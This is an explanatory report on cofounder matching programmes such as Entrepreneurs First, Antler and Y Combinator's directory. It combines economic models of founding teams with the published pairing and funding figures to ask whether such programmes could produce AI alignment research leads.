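# Cofounder matching: forming founding teams from strangers, and whether it could produce alignment research leads

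## What cofounder matching is and what it is meant to achieve

Cofounder matching is any organised process that helps people find a partner to start an organisation with. Universities, investors and charities run these processes, mostly for technology startups. The typical user wants to found something but doesn't know anyone suitable to do it with.

Cofounder matching runs against the usual advice. Raymond (2025), in *International Co-Founder Matching Analysis*, drew on more than fifty online sources and interviews with nine organisations. Most of the sources agreed that the best place to look for a cofounder is one's own network, ideally among people one has already worked with. In McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, Clifford recalled that Silicon Valley had a mantra against starting a company with a stranger. He and Alice Bentinck built their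 firm, Entrepreneurs First (founded in 2011 as Entrepreneur First), on a method for helping strangers start companies together. Bentinck told Greylock, a venture capital firm that has invested in Entrepreneurs First, that she and Clifford met as colleagues in their first jobs and that their similar backgrounds limited the kinds of company they could start. Matching is meant to remove that limit by introducing people to partners they would never have met at work.

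The idea has since reached charities and AI safety. Catalyze's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* proposed bringing AI safety researchers and engineers together in London with entrepreneurs and generalists to found research organisations in pairs. Its *AI safety incubation program applications open* later invited applicants to a programme of this kind. Such programmes might produce more people able to lead alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. That aim differs from producing successful companies, and most of what is known about matching concerns companies.

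### Directories, cohorts and incubators

The lightest form of matching is an online directory. The most widely used appears to be *Co-Founder Matching*, run by Y Combinator, an American firm that invests in very young startups and coaches them. Y Combinator charges nothing for the service and takes no shares. A user writes a profile, sees other profiles that fit their preferences, and invites anyone who looks interesting. A match means only that the other person has agreed to talk. Users need not have an idea, have left a job, or even have decided to start anything, and a fund manager in Calgary complained to Raymond that many of them were not serious. Raymond nonetheless concluded that the platform had created many long-lasting matches. How much weight this deserves is unclear, because the same survey found nobody with accurate measures of whether matches last.

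A full-time cohort requires far more commitment. Entrepreneurs First assesses applicants individually, before they have a business, a cofounder or an idea, and expects them to move to one of its cities and work there in person. It also offers them a mix of people to team up with. Bentinck told Greylock that about 60% of the intake had a "technical edge", meaning that they had knowledge, or an ability to build something, that very few others had. She described the rest, whom she called catalysts, as restless people, often with some technical training, who have tried several jobs and want to take somebody else's expertise to market.

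The other part is permission to leave a partner. Two people who team up on their own may need months to discover that they work badly together, and by then they have a prototype to argue over. In a cohort, they can try each other for 48 hours and then move on to someone else, with dozens of people in the same room who have also quit their jobs. Bentinck even said that the programme is about social norms that make breaking up acceptable, not about matching. Raymond says that Antler, an investment firm that runs similar residencies, tries to stop participants from committing to one partner too early. *Accelerating connection*, from the University of Cambridge, describes the SYNC programme, which gives 40 participants a weekend of conversations and then four weeks of short sprints with possible partners.

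An incubator of the third kind provides both the idea and the people. Charity Entrepreneurship, which launches non-profits, has a research team that analyses hundreds of possible charities a year and, according to its *Incubation Program*, presents the best five or six to participants. *How it works* describes the standard eight-week programme. For the first five weeks, participants work in changing pairs on things a new charity would need, such as a budget, a cost-effectiveness analysis or a founders' agreement. Each week they say which ideas and partners they prefer, and their answers influence the next week's pairings. Senior staff then recommend teams, taking into account these preferences and the impact each team might have. The pairs spend the last three weeks writing a proposal, and an outside network of funders decides on funding.

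AIM, which runs the programme, is loosening this design for an animal welfare round in February 2027. The round will mostly offer "frontier problems" instead of finished plans, and Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare* describes three extra funded months for new pairs to look for a solution. Of all these designs, this one most resembles the position of a new research group, which usually starts with a question and has to work out the approach.

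### One participant's route through a cohort

Hanna is an invented applicant whose route follows the way Entrepreneurs First and Antler describe their programmes. She is 27 and has a doctorate in computer vision and an idea she half believes in. She applies alone. The interviewers care less about the idea than about what she has built and how she compares with her peers. They accept her, and she resigns from her job and moves to London.

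The programme opens with a residential weekend where all the participants meet. This can be unpleasant. A participant in Antler's *How Charlotte and Oleg teamed up* recalls facing 97 fellow cohort members and being terrified that no one would want to work with her. Hanna meets Daniel, a former product manager, and they agree to do a trial project, a short piece of joint work that helps two people decide whether to start a company together. They give themselves 48 hours to find out whether warehouses would pay for software that spots damaged goods. Daniel speaks to six managers by phone, Hanna builds a crude demonstration, and they decide to keep working together.

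Ten days later they have stalled. Daniel keeps changing which customer they are targeting, and Hanna keeps improving a model nobody has asked for. *Finding a co-founder and Fierce Conversations*, a set of training slides from Entrepreneurs First, teaches participants to ask what they know now that they did not know that morning, and to look for a team that makes more progress together than its members would apart. Hanna and Daniel fail both tests, and Hanna says so. No company exists and neither of them holds shares. By the afternoon both are talking to other people. This is a trial split, which means a pairing ends during a programme, before the team has funding.

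Her second partner is Marta, a pharmacist who went on to run operations for a chain of clinics. Within a week Marta has persuaded her old employer to share photographs of spoiled medicine packaging, Hanna's software is sorting them, and the chain has agreed to a pilot. In week eight they tell the staff that they are a team. They then pitch to an investment committee, which at Antler consists of the firm's local and global partners and outside investors. If the committee says yes, they have a funded company. If not, Hanna may well join a company started by earlier participants, which Bentinck told Greylock is one of the most common ways out for people who do not found a company.

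Suppose the committee says yes, and Marta leaves two years later. That is a founder departure, in which a founder leaves an organisation that already exists and has funding. By then there are shares to divide, and employees and customers who relied on her. In a trial split, the pair lose a few days, and the programme wants such splits to happen. How to Be Founder's *Should you give your co-founder feedback* advises that if honest feedback is going to break up a pair, it should do so early. A programme with many trial splits may therefore be working as intended, and its split rate does not measure how often funded founders part.

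Whether early splits prevent later departures is an open question. They may remove weak pairs before much depends on them, but a few weeks of shared enthusiasm may also hide the disagreements over money or control that end partnerships later. Programmes differ on how to bring these disagreements out. Raymond reports that Antler pushes pairs to talk about core values, family and equity very early. Entrepreneurs First's *Start a company with a stranger* accepts that partners should agree on roles and equity, but says that sharing dreams and values teaches them nothing about how far they could go, and that productivity is the only real test. Good follow-up data could settle the matter, but hardly anyone collects it. One partial exception in Raymond's survey is a climate technology scheme at Columbia University, which pays experts for up to 120 hours of trial work with a startup and requires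 the startups to report back for three years.

### What a research lead is

A research lead is someone who can choose a research direction, run a project without supervision and supervise others. The 2022 guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, borrowing from the researcher Rohin Shah, distinguishes leads, who add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, from contributors, who add it mainly by carrying them out quickly. Each needs some of the other's skill. A 2026 advert for a *Research Lead* at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety institute, puts more emphasis on supervision. FAR.AI wants someone to set an agenda, build a team around it and mentor junior staff while still writing code. It would let the lead run that team with an engineering co-lead, so at least one employer thinks two people can share part of the job.

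Alignment groups want more research leads because each lead can supervise only a few juniors well. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for the field, heard about this bottleneck in 23 interviews in late 2025. A new lead can also open a line of work that nobody is pursuing. But Kairos and Constellation, which run talent programmes in AI safety, argued in 2026 that generalists and founders are scarcer than researchers.

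Founding a company does not make someone a research lead. Hanna and Marta proved themselves by winning a pilot customer within a week, but researchers can seldom tell that quickly whether a direction is worthwhile. Theoretical alignment work is the hardest to judge because, according to the 2022 guide, it gets so little feedback from reality.

### Selection, combination and learning

A matching programme could add capable leaders by selecting capable people, by combining people into teams, or by helping participants learn. Any of these could explain a matched team's success, so every finding about matched teams needs to be interpreted with all three in mind.

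Selection means that the programme identifies people who can lead, without making them more able. Clifford told Greylock that his firm looks for people with extraordinary potential who do not yet have the credentials to prove it. Trial projects then let staff and peers watch those people at work. Selection helps when a funder backs someone it would otherwise have missed, so it adds nothing if Hanna would have found money and a partner anyway.

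Cofounder matching can pair people who together can do what neither could alone. Bentinck's example was Nostos Genomics, a company that speeds up the diagnosis of genetic diseases. One founder, David, had a non-technical degree and a record of getting improbable student projects funded, and the other, Rocio, was a doctor turned genetics researcher. Bentinck thought neither could have created the company alone. Catalyze hopes for the same effect from its plan to pair researchers with entrepreneurs. If it works, the two can lead together but may lose that ability when one of them leaves. Pairing also uses two people to fill one leadership role, which is wasteful if either could have led alone.

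People could learn from working with a cofounder, and would remain more capable even after the pair dissolved. Charity Entrepreneurship says that nobody arrives qualified to start a charity, and that its training is meant to change this. One of its founders, Keyur Doolabh, said that in eight weeks he went from never having thought he could found a charity to feeling confident that he might be good at it. But confidence is weak evidence of skill, and participants also get lectures, templates and staff feedback, so any improvement might have little to do with the partner. The 2022 guide ranks mentorship from a great researcher, with practice in a good environment, as the most important thing for becoming a good research lead. A cofounder may not provide that mentorship, because cofounders are usually peers.

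To tell the three apart in Hanna's case, researchers would need to know how she would have fared without the programme, or with a different partner. Nobody can observe that, so they have to compare her with other people, and the comparison easily goes wrong. A selection effect is a difference in results that comes from who entered a programme or team, not from what the programme or team did. Suppose a programme admits 100 people and 30 of them start lasting organisations, while only 5 of 100 rejected applicants do. The programme appears to make success six times as likely, but if those 30 would have succeeded anyway, all it did was pick well. Real programmes are very selective; Antler's Canadian branch accepts roughly 2% of applicants, according to Raymond.

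Selection continues after admission. Participants choose one another, so those who end up alone include people nobody wanted to work with, and a funder then chooses among the pairs. Comparing funded pairs with people who stayed solo therefore mixes the benefit of having a partner with the effect of whatever made someone attractive as a partner.

Random assignment is the standard remedy. A lottery, rather than a judge or the participants, decides who gets what, so with enough people the groups are alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. If the lottery assigns places in a programme, the results show the effect of the whole programme but not which part caused it. If it assigns partners, the results show how much the partner matters, and researchers who later test each person separately can see whether any of the benefit stayed with the individual. But partners assigned by lottery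 haven't chosen each other. Hanna turned down Daniel and kept Marta, and an experiment that had assigned her to either of them would have removed the choice that a cohort exists to offer.

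## Theory: when two founders do better than one

A small model shows how much the right partner could be worth to someone like Hanna. Suppose an organisation must build a product and sell it, and each founder has a score between 0 and 1 for each job. Output is the two scores multiplied together, so a weakness in one job reduces the value of the work done in the other, as when excellent software earns almost nothing because nobody can sell it.

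Hanna scores 0.9 at building and 0.3 at selling, so alone she produces 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Marta scores 0.3 at building and 0.9 at selling, so she also produces 0.27. If they found a company together and each does the job she is better at, they produce 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That is three times what either produces alone, or 50% more per person. These figures leave out the time and output that partners lose to meetings, misunderstandings and disputes. The pair could lose a third of their output this way and still match the combined 0.54 they would produce separately.

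If a founder with 0.4 at building and 0.9 at selling pairs with one who has 0.4 and 0.3, together they make 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is exactly what the first founder makes alone. Pairing cannot supply a skill that both partners lack. If they share the output equally, the stronger founder's income falls from 0.36 to 0.18 while the weaker one's rises from 0.12 to 0.18, so the stronger founder should refuse the match even though the weaker one should want it. A programme that pushed them together would lower their total output from 0.48 to 0.36.

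The model assumes that partners can divide the work cleanly, but some work is hard to divide. To decide what to build, somebody has to know both what is technically possible and what customers will pay for. If Hanna and Marta make such decisions jointly and their abilities average out, they score 0.6 on each skill and make only 0.36. Choosing a research direction may be similarly hard to divide. One experiment suggests that teams of opposite specialists do no better than other teams, which would count against the model. In *Jacks of All Trades*, a field experiment with 179 teams of children in an entrepreneurship course, combining different specialists was a poor substitute for having members with balanced skills.

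### Balanced founders

In *Entrepreneurship* (2003), the economist Edward Lazear explains why a founder working alone needs balanced skills. In his model, employers pay people for their best skill, so an employee with skills x₁ and x₂ earns max(x₁, x₂). A founder's weakest skill limits her income, so she earns λ × min(x₁, x₂), where λ is the market value of entrepreneurial talent. People start a business when they would earn more as founders than as employees.

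Lazear compares two students who each score 1,200 in total on the American college entrance test, one with 600 in each part and the other with 800 and 400. If λ is 1.5, the balanced student would earn 900 as a founder and 600 as an employee, so she founds a company. The lopsided student would earn 600 as a founder and 800 as an employee, so he takes a job. He would found a company only if λ exceeded 2. Lazear's formula is stricter than multiplying the two skills, since improving a founder's stronger skill adds nothing to their earnings, but he notes that the intuition holds for any production in which a founder's skills complement each other.

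Hanna might choose badly if she hired a salesperson instead of taking on a cofounder. Lazear argues that founders must know enough about a field to judge the people they hire in it, and someone who scores 0.3 at selling may not be able to tell a good seller from a confident one. Choosing a cofounder poses the same problem, but a trial project handles it better than an interview. Hanna did not need to understand selling to judge Marta, because Marta found a customer within a week.

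Lazear's evidence came from about 5,000 alumni of Stanford's business school. When alumni had held fewer than three earlier roles, 3% of the jobs they began were as founders of a business, compared with 29% when they had held more than 16. The pattern also appeared when Lazear compared people with similar amounts of experience, which matters because older people have had more time both to hold roles and to found companies. The figures show who becomes a founder but provide little evidence about who does it well, and they combine solo founders with members of teams.

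*Sorting into Entrepreneurial Teams* (Acabbi, Alati and colleagues, 2025) adds partners to this kind of model. Each person meets one other person at random, and can then take a job, found a company alone or found one with the person they met. A team forms only if both prefer it. Among people with the same overall ability, the model predicts that those with the most uneven skills are the most likely to join a team, because a partner can supply the skills they lack. If specialists founded companies alone as readily as equally able generalists, that would be evidence against both this model and Lazear's.

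In Lazear's model, a future founder has reason to work on her weaker skill because it limits her. Once Marta does the selling, Hanna's selling score makes no difference to output unless it passes 0.9, so pairing removes her reason to improve it. Acabbi and colleagues instead suppose that each partner may gradually learn what the other knows, and they set the team's level in each skill close to the better partner's. In the two-skill model, the extreme case, the team's level equals the better partner's. The same formula therefore describes both a pair who divide the work and a pair who teach each other, so the pair's results alone cannot show which happened.

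### Strong partners and O-rings

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) extends multiplication to any number of tasks. The theory is named after the seals whose failure in cold weather caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode, even though none of its thousands of other parts was comparably faulty. A worker's quality is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, when that worker does the task. Output is calculated by multiplying these shares, so halving quality in two tasks cuts output to a quarter. More workers cannot make up for lower quality in a task; for example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one.

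Real organisations need far more than two things done. With ten tasks done at 0.9 each, output is 0.35, and if one of them falls to 0.3, output drops to 0.12. Finding someone who can do that task at 0.9 triples output, as it did for Hanna.

Kremer was mainly interested in who ends up working with whom. Suppose two people have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.5, and each firm needs two tasks done. Pairing like with like gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Strong workers are worth most to firms that already have strong workers, so those firms outbid the others for them. This fits the case for pairing opposites, because Hanna and Marta are equally strong but at different jobs. Acabbi and colleagues expect the best teams to combine similar overall talent with different specialisms. A matching programme that spread its strongest participants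 among the weaker ones would lower total output, and the strongest would have good reason to resist.

Kremer also describes a case where mixing skill levels works better than matching them. Suppose two pilots share one critical task, and the flight is safe if either succeeds. If two pilots who each succeed 90% of the time fly together, their flights are safe 99% of the time. If two who each succeed 50% of the time fly together, theirs are safe 75% of the time, so the two crews average 87%. Putting one stronger and one weaker pilot in each crew raises the average to 95%. Cofounders who mainly check each other's work may be more like these pilots than like specialists on a production line. The O-ring account would also fit founding teams badly if a weak cofounder did little damage to a strong one, or if longer hours could make up for poor work.

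### Searching by trial

These models treat skills as known, but strangers do not know each other's skills, and how well two people work together may depend on things that neither could report about themselves. Boyan Jovanovic's 1979 theory of job matching deals with this problem for workers and firms. In his model, nobody knows at the start how productive a match will be. Both sides learn this gradually from output, which also depends on luck, and the worker leaves once the match looks worse than starting again elsewhere.

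An uncertain partner can therefore be worth more than a familiar one. Suppose Hanna has a friend with whom she would certainly form a team worth 0.5, and meets a stranger with whom the team is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.2. Both options average 0.5. But if she can try the stranger for a few days and then go back to the friend if it goes badly, she gets 0.8 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.65. The advantage disappears if leaving the stranger is slow and expensive, which may be why the usual advice against founding with strangers makes more sense outside a programme than inside one.

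Short trials let a founder test more potential partners, which raises the chance of finding a good fit. Suppose each trial independently has a one in five chance of revealing a good fit. The chance that eight trials all fail is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so the chance of finding at least one fit is about 83%. At 48 hours each, eight trials take 16 days. Someone who spent three months on each partner could try only two in half a year and would have a 36% chance of finding a fit.

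Frequent early splits can be a sign that the matching process works. In this example, four trials in five end in a split, even though most participants find a partner. A participant who stops at the first fit will go through more than three splits on average. If a programme had very few splits, its participants might be unusually easy to match, but more likely they were settling for the first person they tried.

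*Partnership as Experimentation* applies the same reasoning to whole businesses. Its model treats potential partners like slot machines whose odds the player can learn only by playing. When partners can leave freely, many partnerships end early because people in weaker matches leave to look for better ones. Many of the better matches then become corporations, which are harder to dissolve and so commit the partners to each other. The paper tests these predictions on 12,000 enterprises established in Egypt between 1910 and 1949 and concludes that partnerships helped more productive firms to form. A cohort follows a similar sequence, with trials that are easy to end first and a company with shares afterwards. The rate of break-ups may fall because bad matches have already ended, but also because partners who stay together get better at working together. Comparing funded pairs would be a better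 test. If trials filter out bad matches, pairs who had tried several partners should part less often than similar pairs who kept their first.

The 83% depends heavily on the trials being independent. Suppose that half the participants fit with two partners in five and the other half fit with nobody. On average, one trial in five still succeeds, but after eight trials only 49% of participants have found a fit. Someone whose first three trials failed has an 82% chance of being in the half that fits with nobody. So a programme should worry if its participants' chances fall with each split, although they might also fall because the most attractive partners leave the pool first.

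Trial results can also be wrong. Suppose one pair in five is a good fit, and a short project goes well for 90% of good fits and 20% of bad ones. Then only 53% of the pairs whose project goes well are good fits. Among pairs who also do well on a second, equally informative project, about 84% would be good fits. But more short projects would do little to reveal disagreements over money or control.

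All this assumes that people meet suitable partners. *How Do Founding Teams Form?* (2022) divides the search into four steps: activation (someone starts looking), evaluation (they assess possible partners), approach (they ask one of them) and reciprocation (that person says yes). In this theory, founders with higher and less flexible aspirations are more likely to look beyond the people they know. A matching programme may therefore select for unusually ambitious people. In a later version of their paper, Acabbi, Alati and colleagues (2026) found that founders disproportionately meet people with skills like their own. In their model of the Portuguese economy, this bias and the ordinary difficulty of finding a partner each lower output by 13%. These figures estimate what a whole economy might gain from better meetings, and nobody knows how much of that gain a matching programme could achieve.

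### When no pairing is stable

People in a cohort also compete for one another, and sometimes no set of pairs is stable. The standard example is the "problem of the roommates" in Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (2013, a reprint of a 1962 article). Four people have to form two pairs. A ranks B first and C second, B ranks C first and A second, and C ranks A first and B second. All three rank D last. In each of the three possible arrangements, two people prefer each other to their partners.

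| Pairs | Who would leave | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | B and C | B likes C best, and C prefers B to D |
| B with C, A with D | C and A | C likes A best, and A prefers C to D |
| A with C, B with D | A and B | A likes B best, and B prefers A to D |

If B and C leave their partners in the first arrangement to team up, and A and D then pair with each other, the result is the second arrangement. The same kind of switch turns the second into the third and the third back into the first. D's preferences never matter. More trials would not help, because everyone already knows whom they want.

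The problem cannot arise if every pair must take one person from each of two groups. Gale and Shapley proved that a stable set of pairs then always exists, and showed how to find one. Everyone in one group proposes to their favourite in the other. Those who receive proposals provisionally keep the best one and reject the rest, and the rejected propose to their next choice, until nobody is rejected. Afterwards, any proposer who would prefer somebody else's partner has already been rejected by that person for someone they liked more. A cohort could use this method by requiring every team to join a technical founder to a commercial one, but two engineers who worked superbly together could then not start a company together. If 60 of 100 participants were technical and 40 commercial, 20 of the technical participants would also have no partner.

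A cycle also cannot arise if partners always value their pairing equally, as they would if they cared only about output and split it in half. The most productive possible pair would choose each other and stay, then the best pair among the rest would do the same, until no more pairs could form. Partners might value a pairing differently if one cares about the idea and the other about the company. The example also assumes that preferences stay fixed, whereas trial projects are meant to change them. If participants kept returning to partners they had already left, that would suggest a cycle, but if they moved on to new people and then settled, learning would be the better explanation.

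### How many founders

Adding founders beyond two can lower output, because every pair of founders has to get along. Among n founders there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two founders form one pair, three form three, four form six and five form ten. Suppose each pair reduces output by 5%. Hanna and Marta already cover both jobs at 0.9, so adding founders who are no better at either job would only reduce output.

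| Founders | Links | Output after coordination costs | Equal share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

With three founders, Hanna would earn less than she would alone. That changes if the company also needs a third job done that neither she nor Marta does well. Suppose both score 0.3 at handling regulators. As a pair they make 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.24 before losses from coordination. A third founder who scores 0.9 at that job raises this to 0.73, and the gain is far larger than the loss from two extra links between founders. The case for another founder therefore depends on the team lacking a specific skill, and on that work being too important or too hard to judge to leave to an employee.

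Each additional founder leaves the others with a smaller share of the company. A founder who keeps half the profit from an extra evening's work still does all of that work, and so has less reason to do it. Economists call this moral hazard. Lee (2017), in *Why Form Business Partnerships?*, fitted a matching model to partnerships among startup owners and estimated the resulting loss at 39% of the entire gain from partnership. Higher productivity accounted for 85% of that gain overall, but among the poorest fifth of partners, better access to money accounted for 85%. Some founders may therefore choose a partner for their savings, which the two-skill model ignores.

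Adding cofounders also reduces each founder's control. A solo founder can decide alone, two equal partners can block each other, and any two of three equal partners can overrule the third. Founders of a charity have no shares to divide, but they still have to make decisions together.

The formula for links applies when every founder must coordinate with every other. If one of them runs the organisation and the others deal mainly with her, five founders need four links instead of ten. Teams that grew without spending more time on coordination or having more disputes would be evidence against the steeper coordination burden, unless they had been better at working together from the start.

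## What Entrepreneur First, Antler and Y Combinator report

If short trials help strangers find good partners, people in a cohort should try several partners, most trial pairs should split, and many participants should still end up in a team. Figures from Entrepreneur First and from a participant in one of its cohorts roughly fit this pattern. But all three operators publish far more about applicants and company valuations than about pairs, and none appears to publish the share of funded teams still intact a year later.

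### Entrepreneurs First

The programme has two stages of about twelve weeks each. In the first, called Form, participants spend eight weeks testing partners and ideas, and teams pitch to an investment committee in the remaining four, according to Entrepreneurs First. Teams that win funding move to San Francisco for the second, Launch, which ends with pitches to outside investors. For 2027, Entrepreneurs First lists programmes in London and Bangalore and an eight-week San Francisco residency for young Europeans. People based in the US can apply at any time.

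Entrepreneur First says it gives each London participant £6,000 towards living costs. If the committee approves a team, the firm invests $125,000 for 8% of the company. The team can take a further $125,000 from the firm and a partner investor if it moves to San Francisco and incorporates in Delaware. Participants who never form a company keep the £6,000. Clifford explained in Clare News' *Investing in talent* that the firm pays people in return for the option to invest if they create a company.

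Staff select the participants and advise them on whom to try working with, but participants pick their own partners. In a 2019 interview, SeedTable's *The counterintuitive ideas that make Entrepreneur First work*, Clifford said he didn't believe the method would work with a random sample of the population, because it needs smart, driven people with a carefully chosen mix of skills, plus a time limit and incentives. In Airtree's *An aspiring founder's guide to finding your edge, idea and co-founder*, he said the best founders leave the wrong teams quickly, though they don't necessarily choose well on the first day. He also advised new pairs to talk to potential customers together immediately, because two people who want to build different things find it hard to hide this from someone who might buy the product.

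Bentinck told Greylock that participants test about two and a half cofounders in the eight weeks, and that 80% find one. Entrepreneurs First still tells applicants that 80% of participants will find a cofounder within eight weeks, and says elsewhere that around 80% will find a cofounder and settle on an idea. *Entrepreneur First*, a promotional profile from Innovations of the World, describes this as an "80% success rate" in pairing complementary cofounders.

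The 80% counts people who find a partner, whether or not their team wins funding. The firm does not say which cohorts the figure covers, or whether it includes people whose partnerships break up within a few weeks. The figure has stayed the same since about 2020, although the firm has since closed its programmes in Singapore, Berlin, Toronto and Paris (Sifted, *Entrepreneurs First scraps France and Germany schemes in favour of US*, 2025). It therefore looks more like a rule of thumb than a recent measurement.

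Castillo's *My Experience at Entrepreneur First* describes joining a cohort of about 50 people in Berlin in autumn 2022. By another participant's count, the cohort formed 49 teams, 13 of which pitched to the investment committee. Roughly half of the participants had no team by the end of Form.

So 36 of the 49 teams, or 73%, never pitched. If nearly all the teams were pairs, each participant tried about two partners on average, which is close to Bentinck's figure, and about 26 people pitched, which is half the cohort rather than 80%. Both numbers could be right, because some participants may have found a partner and then lost them. Castillo was surprised by how many people dropped out after realising they did not want to start a business. This cohort may also have been unusually unlucky.

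Trying two or three partners in eight weeks is far fewer than 48-hour trials would allow. People need time to meet, and a pair that gets through the first two days may carry on for weeks before splitting. If each trial has a one in five chance of a good fit, as in the earlier example, someone who tries two or three partners would find a good fit less than half the time. A programme could still report a higher pairing rate if people settled for doubtful partners as the deadline approached. In Berlin, anyone without a team after eight weeks had to leave.

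Castillo tried three teams. He and his last cofounder pitched to the committee, which turned them down. By then he had spoken to more than a hundred potential customers. He had not been comfortable doing this before, and he credited the programme's pressure with getting him to do it. He was less happy with the weekly check-ins. Staff graded participants after these meetings, so people used them to pitch and avoided difficult questions that might make them look weak. The committee also considered what these staff thought of each team, so a pair with doubts about each other would have had some reason to hide them from the people best placed to help.

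Another participant, gregario, never found a partner. In *Entrepreneur First London*, gregario recalls a cohort of about 80 people and roughly 45 one-to-one coffees in the first 15 working days. Two pairings nearly worked. In one, both people could build the product but neither wanted to sell it, the mismatch the two-skill model predicts. In the other, the partners got on well but could not agree on a problem worth solving. Scores for building and selling would not have revealed that disagreement, which could easily arise between two researchers with different views about which direction matters.

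Both participants said they would do it again, and gregario did. But people who left early or felt badly treated may be less likely to write about it, and we can't tell from either account how often a refusal or a failed search ends this well.

Around 2020, Clifford told Greylock that about 800 people a year went through the programme and that well over 100 companies a year came out of it. If each company had two founders, at least a quarter of participants ended up with a funded company. New Books Network credits the firm with helping over 3,000 people build 500 companies in total, which would be about a third on the same assumption.

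### Antler

Antler's residencies once followed a fairly standard plan, described in a New York University notice (NYU, 2020). For ten weeks, 75 to 100 founders received $2,500 a month while they looked for partners and ideas. Teams then pitched for $100,000 in exchange for 10% of the company, and those that succeeded received a second phase of support.

Antler's program now varies by location. *Where UK founders start and scale* describes Antler's 2025 UK residency, which lasted eight weeks, or ten or more for teams invited to pitch. Successful teams received £120,000 for 10% of the company and paid Antler a £40,000 service fee. Antler's *Founder Application Guide* describes a six-week program in Singapore that offers $150,000 for 10%. It is for teams that are already building, so it involves little or no cofounder search. In continental Europe, according to the listings site Superscout,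 complete teams stay for about six weeks and people who still need a cofounder stay for about ten.

Funding has also grown. Fortune (2026) puts the initial investment at up to $400,000. City AM's *Antler bets on the UK's next generation of founders* reports that each of the 80 founders in a 2026 London residency receives a £500,000 commitment, but this is probably the maximum for a successful team. The 13 British startups that Antler funded from its April 2026 cohort shared £2.7 million, or about £208,000 each.

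Many Antler residents arrive with a cofounder. *Further, Faster* (Guedes, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 people applied to the Sydney residency that opened in July 2026. Antler interviewed over 800 of them and admitted 83. About 57% of those admitted came alone, so about 36 already had cofounders. City AM describes a London team of three Spaniards who arrived with a music product they had been developing for 18 months, dropped it in the first week and won funding for something else. Antler may have helped them a great deal, but it did not match them, so its count of funded companies overstates how many came from matching.

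The smallest residency with full entry and funding figures is Antler's first in Spain and Portugal. Antler received 1,500 applications, admitted 60 people and invested in ten of them, or one in six, across four companies (Antler, 2023). It does not say how many of the other 50 had formed a team, so they could have failed to find partners or failed to persuade the committee. The mix of skills may have made pairing harder, because about 38 residents had business backgrounds and only 18 were technical. Even if every technical resident had paired with a business resident, 20 business residents would have had no technical partner. Seven of the business residents could build a product themselves, which would have helped a little.

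Other Antler figures imply a higher success rate. In 2021, when Grinda (2021) interviewed its founders, Antler was selecting 1,500 people a year from 50,000 candidates and funding about 250 projects. With two or three founders each, those projects would have included a third to a half of the people selected. The London figures for April 2026 give about the same range. Antler says around 80 people join each UK residency, and 13 teams of two or three would contain 26 to 39 of them.

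Antler's *How to build a strong co-founding team* (2023), which sets out what the firm had learned about teams by its thousandth investment, recommends two or three founders whose skills do not overlap, drawn from three types: someone who can sell, someone who can build, and someone who knows the field deeply. The founders should share goals and values, and enjoy each other's company enough to spend more than a hundred hours a week together. Entrepreneur First also favors complementary skills, but Clifford told Airtree that he doesn't think it matters whether cofounders are friends, as long as there is no tension from the start and they make each other more successful.

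Antler has made a thousand investments but does not compare its successful teams with its unsuccessful ones. Instead, it cites other sources, including a finding by the investment firm First Round that teams of two or three perform 163% better than solo founders, and a count of founders at 195 companies worth over a billion dollars. The count includes only successful companies, so it cannot show which team size succeeds most often. Antler's own portfolio would reveal little about solo founders, because its policy is to back teams of two or three.

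### Y Combinator

Y Combinator reports by far the largest numbers, which cover the earliest stage of cofounder matching. When its directory opened to everyone in July 2021, Li (2021), an engineer on the project, reported 9,000 matches among 4,500 founders. By October, Li and Bernstein (2021), in *What do people want in a co-founder?*, counted 16,000 profiles, 130,000 invitations and 33,000 matches. By 2026, Y Combinator was advertising more than 100,000 matches.

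Since a match is an accepted invitation, these figures mean that users accepted about one invitation in four. The average user had 3.6 matches, each a chance of a first conversation. Li encourages matched users to meet and then, if it seems right, to do a trial project with a deadline and clear goals. Nobody has published how many do. Li and Bernstein report that half of the users who said they had met their match did so within 6.2 days, but they don't report what share of matches led to a meeting.

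The directory is more informative about what people want. Engineers are in short supply, with 31% of users offering engineering and 62% wanting a cofounder who could do it. More users offered sales and marketing (52%) than wanted it (37%). Most engineers (74%) wanted a partner who could sell, though 44% wanted another engineer. About 79% of users had a preference about how many hours a partner could work in the coming weeks, and 74% preferred shared interests, but no more than 15% considered either essential.

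Their choices were consistent with this. In 68% of matches, one person was technical and the other was not. Since 42% of users called themselves technical, random pairing would have produced about 49%, so users sought complementary skills to some degree. In 73% of matches, one founder was working on an idea and the other was not attached to one. People without a fixed idea also got more matches than average, 5.1 each. That could be a problem for a research programme whose applicants all have their own agendas, because two people who each insist on their own idea have little reason to team up.

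There is no published total of companies founded through the directory. Li knew of two whose founders had met there and won places in Y Combinator's summer 2021 programme. Y Combinator's page for the directory now features four companies from its programmes: Whalesync, AccessOwl, Pledge Health and clearspace. A rate of two companies from 9,000 matches, or one for every 4,500, greatly understates the directory's success, because it leaves out every company that Y Combinator did not fund and most of the matches were only a few months old.

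### From 100 participants to a funded company

The table puts the published figures side by side. "No figure" means that the operator does not appear to have published one.

| Stage | Entrepreneurs First, all sites, about 2020 | Entrepreneurs First, Berlin, 2022 | Antler, Spain and Portugal, 2023 | Antler, London, spring 2026 | Y Combinator directory, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | About 800 people a year | About 50 people | 60 people | About 80 people | 16,000 profiles |
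| Paired | 80% of people | 49 trial teams | No figure | No figure | 33,000 accepted invitations |
| Split during the programme | No figure | Up to 36 teams | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Funded | Over 100 companies a year | No figure; 13 teams pitched | 10 people in 4 companies | 13 companies | No total |
| Intact a year later | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
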